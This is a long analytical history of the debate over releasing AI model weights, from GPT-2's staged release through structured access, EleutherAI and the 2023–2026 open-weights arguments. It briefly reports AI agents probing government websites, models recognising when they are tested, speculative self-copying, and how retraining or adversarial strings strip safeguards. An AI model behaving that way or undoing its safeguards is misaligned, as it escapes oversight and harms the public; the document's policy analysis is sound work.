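Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. He knew of no simple, fully effective fix except replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

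Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble these cases because it can imitate people and so exploit habits that society depends on. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. A phone company could try to detect synthetic voices, but it might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices.

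They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They did not measure how often. The argument is also less persuasive for AI that finds flaws in software, because programmers can patch those flaws.

### Applying the test to synthetic text

Publishing GPT-2's weights helped many potential attackers, because anyone with a suitable computer could then use the model, including people who could never have trained it. It helped the largest defenders less, because companies such as Facebook employed AI researchers who could build a similar generator. Smaller websites had more to gain from a ready-made detector, which OpenAI could publish separately.

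Publication can also alert people to a danger they had not noticed. But the main danger of GPT-2 was obvious from the samples, so releasing the weights added little to the warning.

Detectors were the most promising defence, but an attacker with a copy of one could use it to discard the articles it flagged. When the Grover team filtered their generator's articles this way, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A large website can at least install a better detector for all its users. Nobody can change readers' habits all at once, and readers who become suspicious of everything may stop believing true reports as well.

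By this reasoning, the weights helped attackers more, while the samples and detectors were more useful to defenders. The framework cannot measure how much harm an open release would have done, and OpenAI found little misuse of the smaller models. This would not have reassured Shevlane and Dafoe, who thought researchers should judge the whole family of models that might follow. Grover and CTRL, the next models, supported their view because they were already much easier to steer than GPT-2.

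### GPT-3 as a paid service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send text to the model over the internet and receive its reply. OpenAI did not release the model's weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that approved customers could use it free for two months, and said that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

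OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights:

1. Selling access would help to pay for research, safety work and policy work.
2. The models were so expensive and difficult to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights.
3. OpenAI could change or end access if the models turned out to have harmful uses, which it could not do after an open release.

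The second reason was a good one, because a small business could not have run GPT-3 on an ordinary computer. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. At four bytes each, they take up about 700 gigabytes, compared with about 6 for GPT-2. Hibbard had expected the cost of computing to keep advanced AI in the hands of a few institutions. An API partly removes that barrier, because customers share the developer's machines.

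OpenAI reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI was wary of applications that let people generate unlimited text on any subject, and preferred those with length limits, filters or a person checking the results. It banned spam, harassment and astroturfing.

In September Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) said that this would not affect customers of the API. CNN (2020) reported Musk's complaint that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI had in effect become a for-profit company and should change its name to "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended OpenAI. He thought it had to become more commercial to compete with the corporate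 laboratories and was still working to benefit humanity.

OpenAI had openly listed its commercial motive first. But critics had reason to distrust the safety argument, because it justified what a business would want to do anyway. The reviews delayed or excluded paying customers, which is some evidence that OpenAI meant the argument. The exclusive licence is harder to explain by safety, which might justify licensing a powerful model to very few companies but not choosing OpenAI's largest investor as the only one.

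### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a general name to OpenAI's approach to GPT-3. Under structured access, people use a model through a controlled service without getting the weights. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from altering the system or building a copy that lacks the use controls. Use controls are weak without these further controls, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals.

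Shevlane began by observing that a model's weights are both information and a tool. A laboratory that can only publish or withhold information has trouble allowing good uses while preventing bad ones, because people who know enough to use a model for good also know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a fully working chatbot.

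A service can be more selective. For example, a company might offer a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Its program could insert a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could monitor what the company sent and notice if the chatbot began answering everything.

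Shevlane did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. The smaller models were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and OpenAI had no control over what people did with them. Staged release delays the developer's loss of control, so it is useful only if the developer learns something or other people prepare in the meantime. A developer that provides structured access can keep learning from real customers and can withdraw a feature years later. But it has to run the service indefinitely, which many universities cannot afford. Shevlane suggested a shared organisation that would host models for many developers and decide who could use them.

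Shevlane also discussed the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replied that open release lets users do as they like but gives them no say in what others do. For example, an employee can download surveillance software but cannot make his boss submit to it. Shevlane preferred to let governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

The surveillance example is convincing because spying on workers requires authority over them. But wider access can help people with little power do things that don't require authority over others, like writing a program or a political leaflet. Shevlane's remedy also depends on institutions that did not yet exist in 2020, when a customer whom OpenAI rejected had no independent body to appeal to.

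### EleutherAI builds open models

Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019 to support the habit of caution. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. They began with computing power that Google was still giving Leahy. Restricted access attracted people to the project, as it had with GPT-2. One volunteer recalled in EleutherAI's *Year One* that he first became interested when he was annoyed at not having access to OpenAI's service.

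OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI assembled its own collection, the Pile, and released it at the end of 2020. In March 2021 it published models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 of similar size. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, provided the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model released in early 2022. CoreWeave asked for no money, but one condition was that EleutherAI publish the weights. The company also liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly, so open release had commercial support too.

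EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that some important safety research is possible only with the weights of a large model. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it, but GPT-3's customers could see only the text it produced. EleutherAI thought the first transformative AI might be a larger version of the same design, so it wanted outsiders to study such models while they were still fairly harmless. GPT-3 had been in use for some time without disaster, so another model of that size seemed unlikely to cause one. EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

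That limit makes Leahy's two decisions easier to reconcile. In 2019 he had wanted to let cautious developers take their time, and EleutherAI was following a model that OpenAI had already put on sale. But the rule protects less as the best models improve, because a model that trails them can still be dangerous.

There is good evidence for the research benefit. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) listed seven studies of language models' limits and ethics that earlier open releases had made possible. It also cited Razeghi and colleagues' finding that GPT-J was much better at arithmetic problems that appeared often in the Pile, which suggests it was partly reproducing memorized answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether this was true of GPT-3, because its training data were secret. This research needed the data, which a developer can publish without the weights.

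Structured access could in principle support some of this work. Shevlane proposed that researchers send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the private model and return the results. But the developer would have to agree. In 2020 OpenAI was giving access to very few academics and prioritizing research on fairness and representation, so researchers with other questions might have waited a long time.

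Second, EleutherAI argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had occurred when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that enlarging a known design was enough to build such a model. It also expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of users to cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and thought these users could build their own models. If both claims are right, withholding the weights can prevent less than 1 per cent of the harm. The claims are more plausible for state propaganda than for fraud, where thousands of criminals with little technical skill can together do a great deal of damage.

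EleutherAI added that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. But after a year and a half, with help from two companies, it had built a model only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Meta did not release OPT-175B, a downloadable model as large as GPT-3, until 2022. GPT-2's full-size rivals had taken four to seven months, so the cost of training now gave a developer a longer lead.

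EleutherAI also accused companies of "security theatre", because a paid API cost them little and let them claim a contribution to safety while cheap human troll farms continued as before. *GPT-NeoX-20B* similarly complained that people who opposed release did not propose to stop using such models themselves, and argued that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. That greater risk is a reason to watch companies and governments closely, but it supports release only if outsiders can use the weights to expose or resist what they do, because they can still use a model after it is published.

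### Guidance for researchers and journals

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, dealt with the research paper itself. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to each of three groups:

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report a paper's purpose, likely consequences and use of computing; discuss consequences with colleagues as a matter of course |
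| Heads of research | Review possible harms early in a project; praise staff who point them out |
| Conferences and journals | Have reviewers judge how seriously a paper discusses its consequences; set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky |

The computing figure shows what an attacker would have to spend to build the same system. Early review lets a team change a project before finishing the work. The Partnership on AI hoped that conferences would then rarely need to withhold a paper.

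The Partnership advised researchers to concentrate on what their own paper adds and to cite others for the general dangers, so that papers on face recognition would not all repeat the same paragraph about surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe had given nearly the opposite advice, that researchers should consider where a whole line of work was heading. The Partnership acknowledged that a small improvement can push a harmful technology into widespread use, and left such cases to the separate risk review.

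In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked researchers to include a broader impact statement in their papers, and the next year it added a checklist that also covered ethics and reproducibility. But a conference has no authority over a company that announces a model on its own website or sells access to it. The Partnership on AI said that common rules for releasing products still had to be developed.

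### Solaiman's scale and the practices that lasted

Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, published in February 2023, she arranged the options from closed to open:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, read about the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
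| Gradual or staged | Use more of it as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Send it requests through a website or app | Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs to it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the data and every other part | GPT-J |

Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it describes how access changes over time. GPT-2, for example, eventually became downloadable. The trade-off is clearer at the other levels, where more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control.

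Solaiman wanted developers to choose a level of access for each system by weighing the concentration of power against the risk of harm. She recommended combining several safeguards, such as filters, limits on how much each user can generate, and clear documentation. She also wanted funding for researchers who lacked computing power, advice from people outside the industry, and legal requirements where they were practical.

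By early 2023, controlled access had proved the most lasting approach. Solaiman found that since GPT-2, developers had increasingly closed or limited access to their language models, especially large ones, while most models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were fairly open. Large companies had both commercial and safety reasons to limit access, so the trend does not show that safety arguments had persuaded them. Model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails, had also become common, though no rule required them.

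Releasing a model in increasing sizes did not become standard, but some developers kept the idea of a trial period. The Swedish team that built GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, first gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had checked by hand. *GPT-SW3* (2023) explains that the team wanted to learn about the model's faults before deciding on an open release, and that it then published the weights for anyone to use, change or sell. Such a trial depends on every early recipient keeping the weights private, but Solaiman warned that researchers tend to share with one another.

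Some developers, including those behind BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, also attached licences that forbade harmful uses. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue people who break it, but the developer usually cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. There was still no accepted standard for a responsible release and no body with the authority to set one, so each developer decided for itself how to release its models.

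## The early arguments in the open-weights debate since 2023

Two events early in 2023 revived the argument about openness. Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, and about a week later someone leaked them publicly. In March, OpenAI launched GPT-4 without saying what data it had trained the model on. Two American senators complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the company had been too open with LLaMA, and many AI researchers criticized OpenAI for becoming too secretive.

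Both sides used arguments that others had made between 2012 and 2019. Sometimes a citation or an author's own words show where an argument came from. In other cases the arguments are only similar, and the later writers may have thought of them independently.

### Sutskever says OpenAI was wrong

Ilya Sutskever is the best-documented link between the two periods. When The Verge asked him in March 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." In the interview, which downes.ca quotes at length, he said that open-sourcing made no sense if AGI was going to be extremely potent, and that he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

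Sutskever had reached much the same conclusion in January 2016, when he summarised Alexander's essay in an email to Musk and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer. The email connects Alexander's argument to OpenAI's later position. It also makes "we were wrong" slightly misleading, because Sutskever had expected for seven years that OpenAI would become less open, and the founders had already privately qualified their promise of openness.

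Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that he put staying ahead of competitors before safety among his reasons for the secrecy about GPT-4. In a talk at Stanford that April, summarised in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepted that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating among the people who build it, but thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He added that existing models were not that capable, although OpenAI had already become closed. By his account, then, the safety argument applied mainly to later systems, and competition explains more of that secrecy. Fortune (2023) reported that the co-founder of a German start-up wanted somebody to ask whether OpenAI would consider changing its name, as Musk had privately suggested to Altman in 2020.

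### Two papers on open models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for restraint. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. Seger and her colleagues thought openness had done much more good than harm so far, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. But they expected that developers would soon build some models for which the risks of release outweighed the benefits, and they thought developers should withhold those models' weights, at least at first.

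Many of the authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. They cited the 2018 report on malicious use, OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and the work of Shevlane and Dafoe, and they thanked Shevlane and Solaiman for comments. They cited neither Bostrom's paper on openness nor Alexander's essay. Their argument therefore grew out of the GPT-2 dispute and only resembles the debate of 2015 and 2016.

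Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were more favourable to release. They defined an open model as one whose weights are widely available, whatever else its developer keeps private. They thought open models had significant benefits and that existing research could not establish how much harm they added. The paper's 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which had published models, though it says its views are not necessarily those of their employers. It includes a short history of the debate that prominently features GPT-2's staged release.

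### Concentrated power

OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that it was safer for many people to have powerful AI than for one company to have it. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI gave a similar reason for publishing the image generator Stable Diffusion. Seger and colleagues quote his objection to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will do for everyone who uses it. Because people increasingly get information and communicate through such models, they wrote, the developer has influence like a social media company's. Someone with a model's weights can change its behaviour to suit a different community or language, and a hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anybody.

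They also thought open models could reduce the risk of many products failing together because they depend on one model, since people adapt open models in more varied ways. Bostrom, however, had feared that laboratories building on the same public code would all inherit the same flaw. Both effects are possible, because retraining may make two copies of a model behave differently without removing a flaw that neither owner has noticed.

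Neither paper claimed that publishing weights would spread power very far. Seger and colleagues pointed out that people who want to "democratise" AI may mean that more people should develop it, use it, profit from it or govern it. Open weights help most with development and least with governance, since they give the general public no say over the rules. A company usually decides alone whether to publish. It may even gain influence by publishing, because outside programmers improve its tools for free and become the easiest people for it to hire. Kapoor and colleagues added that open models were unlikely to weaken the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

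By 2026 there was better evidence about whether open models could compete. Using an index that combines many capability tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Customers had also begun to treat some open models as substitutes for closed ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, could do many of the programming tasks that had raised Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. They claimed that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that had caused great excitement in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but it suggests that serious competition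 for this work began only after the excitement over R1.

These findings support the founders' argument as it applies to ordinary commerce. A company that raises its prices or turns away a customer now has competitors whose products nobody can withdraw. The findings provide less evidence about Altman's main hope, that many AIs could restrain a single dangerous one. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026. It had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

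As in Alexander's essay, whether systems a few months behind could resist the leading one depends on the speed of progress. People who rely on open models also need companies to keep publishing new ones, because downloaded weights soon go out of date.

### The careless developer

Alexander warned in 2015 that openness would let the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI research. In a related argument about weights, Seger and colleagues said that even if a careful developer tests its model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards or retrain it to be better at something harmful. The developer's tests then no longer apply to the modified version.

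Removing a safeguard can be trivial. Anyone could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Teaching a model a new dangerous skill takes more work, because it requires collecting suitable examples and paying for computing. Seger and her co-authors estimated that doing this would take about as much knowledge as a graduate course on machine learning teaches.

Their argument is mostly about people who want to do harm, which Alexander had thought was the wrong worry. After 2023, the debate's focus largely shifted from Dr. Amoral to Dr. Evil. Kapoor and colleagues mentioned AI takeover only in a footnote, as a speculative scenario they would not consider. Seger and her co-authors listed, among the possible dangers, a model that copies itself or acquires money without permission, but called it more speculative than the others. Evidence that open models add little to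 crime or terrorism therefore does not address Alexander's worry.

The closest counterpart to Dr. Amoral in their paper is a well-meaning programmer who builds a product on a flawed model. The flaw passes into the product and anything others build on it. The model's developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Ordinary software updates usually benefit the user, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who liked that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

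Computing costs do little to stop careless people from using a published model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Renting the chips needed to run it cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, the training money would have paid to run one copy continuously for 48 to 97 years.

Later models were more capable, and their safeguards were not always strong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Better reasoning makes a model more useful to criminals if users can still persuade it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and additional training can weaken its safeguards further.

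In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman had remarked earlier that year that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history, so within two years its leaders had said they were wrong both to share models too freely and to share them too little. Before the release, OpenAI tried to measure the worst that people could do with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model as a hostile user might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

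Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model's abilities in these fields as a serious danger. Wallace and his co-authors wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a better test than asking whether the model refused dangerous requests, because it assumed that somebody would remove the refusals. Seger and her co-authors had recommended assessments of this kind in 2023, though OpenAI may not have got the idea from them. The result is reassuring about gpt-oss in the two fields OpenAI tested. But OpenAI tested its own product, and other people may find better ways to retrain it in the years the weights remain available. The model also passed partly because it was weaker than OpenAI's best closed model, so the result does not show that a company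 could safely publish its strongest system.

### The lost option to pause

Bostrom argued in 2016 that openness would make the AI race closer and leave the leader unable to stop for safety work without being overtaken. A later version of this argument appears in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over a competitor.

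This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about why a developer who understands the danger might carry on, although nothing shows that Anthropic took it from him. It is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise to pause. A company may also find it convenient to blame its rivals for a profitable decision, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

A few months later, however, OpenAI twice paused some of its training despite having strong competitors, so a close race did not make pausing impossible. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that it paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after its agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

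Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for both responses, depending on how high the risk is. But a leader can pause for a few weeks much more easily than for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. If the leader stopped for six months and open-weight developers, four months behind, continued at their usual pace, they would make models as good as the leader's available to everyone about two months before the leader finished its safety work.

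These cases concern competition in general, not just openness. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the weights of its best models, and a closed rival can be much closer to the leader than the best open model. Ending open releases would therefore not have given either company a comfortable lead. A leading laboratory also gains little from downloading a model months behind its own. Bostrom worried about leaders publishing their latest methods, which they had mostly stopped doing by 2026.

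Open weights could make an agreement to pause harder to keep. If the leading companies all stopped, developers elsewhere could go on improving the models already in circulation without anyone's permission, though they would start behind those companies.

### Outside scrutiny

Goertzel and Pitt hoped in 2012 that outsiders would find mistakes in public AI code that insiders had missed. Rowan Zellers used a related argument in a 2019 essay defending the release of Grover, his team's fake-news generator. In the later debate over open weights, Seger and colleagues cite that essay when they discuss whether openness helps defenders.

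Open models have benefited research. Kapoor and colleagues list work that relied on them, including studies of privacy, bias and ways to mark AI-written text. In one of these studies, researchers traced how the smallest GPT-2 model predicts which person a sentence will name next. Buck Shlegeris, who had persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of the full GPT-2, was one of the researchers. The study was consistent with that advice because OpenAI had published the smallest model without delay.

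Researchers can also keep using the same open model for years, while companies regularly retire closed ones, so experiments on open models are easier for others to repeat. Some research needs a model without safety filters. For example, a team simulating how people behave online had to let the model write abusive comments, which most closed models would have suppressed.

But a fault that outsiders discover does not always get fixed. Researchers used two open models to develop strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Open weights had helped reveal a weakness throughout the industry and given attackers a way to exploit it. Bostrom's warning that access for safety research also helps people with other aims applies here, though the danger was that safeguards would fail, not that the race to develop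 AI would speed up.

Seger and colleagues thought developers could get much of the benefit without publishing weights. Outside testers can find many simple faults through structured access. When OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of problems with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, though it said few revealed anything its own testers had not seen. Researchers who want to retrain a model or study its inner workings need deeper access. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body should decide who gets it, so that companies could not choose their own critics.

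They also doubted in 2023 that publishing the largest models would help much with explaining how models work internally, because the available techniques did not yet work on models of that size. Many academics could not afford to run such models anyway.

Open weights give evaluators one advantage. *How far behind are open models* explains that some evaluators, including Epoch AI, run open models through independent hosting companies, which can keep secret test questions away from a developer who might otherwise train on them. Evaluators can't do this with a closed model unless its developer agrees. However, a hosting company may run the model badly and make it look weaker than it is.

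Access does not ensure that anyone runs the most useful tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with the tools people already had. It also warned that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes pre-release safety tests less reliable.

### Others will build it anyway

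In 2019, critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 said it was pointless because somebody would soon copy the model. After 2023, people who favoured release more often spoke of marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a December 2023 policy brief that called for comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom had written the brief, turned this comparison into a six-step test and applied it to two kinds of misuse as things stood in early 2024.

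| Step | Searching software for flaws to attack | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who is behind it | Lone hackers, small groups or governments | Individuals and online groups, who target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
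| 3. Assess the existing defences | Defenders used the same tools, and some companies paid for reports of flaws | Websites could remove images, but the software was everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no case in which criminals had used open models this way | Strong, because people had adapted open models to depict particular victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could improve | Fairly easily, since AI also helps defenders | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
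| 6. State the assumptions and doubts | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already published |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. None of the six could therefore show by itself that open models had made society less safe, though this did not mean the studies were wrong.

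The test resembles the argument about copying GPT-2. Both depend on what would happen if the developer did not release the model. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in May 2019, when it released a larger GPT-2 partly because many groups could already train one as good. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the GPT-2 dispute as part of the background, and they cite Shevlane and Dafoe, who had asked whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway. But they say they based the test's steps on how computer-security specialists analyse threats.

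The newer version of the argument requires more than pointing to a rival model, which was enough for a critic in 2019. The sexual images show why the existence of an alternative is not enough. People had been able to make them with Photoshop for decades, but that took skill, and open image models let many more people make them quickly.

The answer also depends on what publication is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals commit 1,000 frauds a year without a certain model, 1,060 if its developer sells controlled access, and 1,100 if it publishes the weights. Publication adds 100 frauds compared with not offering the model, but only 40 compared with selling access. Both figures are correct, so someone who wants to defend a release can choose the smaller one.

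Kapoor and colleagues admitted that the test is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not compare the risks with the benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The test has another weakness, already seen in GPT-2's staged release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that makes an attack 3 per cent more likely to succeed than the last model did, each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance of success by about a third.

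OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with other open models. Wallace and colleagues found that it might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models, without substantially advancing beyond the best of them. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, and through o3 with the "High" level, which served as a fixed limit. A fixed limit stops a series of small increases from adding up unnoticed, provided that the company does not move it.

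The prediction that others would build a similar model has mostly come true, after a delay. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared the two on a set of unusual programming tasks, where an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the leading open model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack and defence skills.

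| Closed model or field | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four to seven months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than a year |
| Average across many tests, early 2026 | Four months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Six to seven months |

These figures come from different methods, so they do not show a steady trend. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months, which is too close to four to prove that the gap was growing. The four-month average may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch's index, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

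Even a few months could give defenders with access to the best closed model time to find and fix software flaws before an equally capable model was available to everyone. Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would keep better access would then hold, but only for defenders whom the closed developers had given access. Their rating of the risk as low applies to the models of early 2024, not to much stronger ones.

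Making the prediction can also help it come true, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020. The companies that built these open models could have kept the weights private.

### What the early writers missed

Writers in 2015 and 2016 did not treat weights as something to release or withhold separately. This omission affects their arguments about secrecy as well as openness. Goertzel and Pitt had warned that a member of a closed group could defect with its knowledge. Such a defector would have had to understand the work and help others repeat it, whereas whoever leaked LLaMA only had to copy some files. Seger and colleagues noted that a model's weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and expected such leaks to be frequent.

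The early writers also gave little thought to retraining. Alexander and Krakovna both stressed thorough testing, and treated safety as something a developer could build into a system. But once the weights are published, a stranger can cheaply undo even a careful developer's safety work by retraining the model. Winning the race would therefore not make it safe for Dr. Good to share what he had built.

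People in the early debate came closer to foreseeing the cost of training. Hibbard and several of Alexander's readers expected powerful AI to need more computing than most people could afford. They did not foresee that the cost would fall mostly on training, while running a finished model remained cheap. Seger and her co-authors estimated in 2023 that training the most advanced models cost $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. So a small number of companies decide what everybody else can download. The volunteers and hobbyists both sides had imagined mostly adapt the models those companies release.

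The cost of training a model with a given ability also falls quickly, as it had for GPT-2. Seger and her co-authors cite estimates that a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Withholding weights therefore delays groups with less money from training an equivalent model, but the delay is much shorter for groups with nearly as much money as the original laboratory.

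Competition between countries played a small part in the early debate. Alexander's parable was about countries that feared one another's bombs, and Musk worried privately in 2017 that China would take whatever OpenAI developed. But the public argument was mainly about Google, and about whether a company or a careless stranger was the greater danger. Hardly anyone considered that companies in a rival country might release some of the strongest open models.

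By 2026, the best open model on Epoch's measure of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An American ban on releasing such models would bind American developers but would not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded. American and Chinese companies could each argue that publishing a similar model adds little risk because the other country's model is already available. In 2019, a laboratory that wanted to hold back a model had to persuade a few students and other laboratories to wait. Holding back open weights in 2026 would require governments that distrust each other to agree on what their companies may publish.
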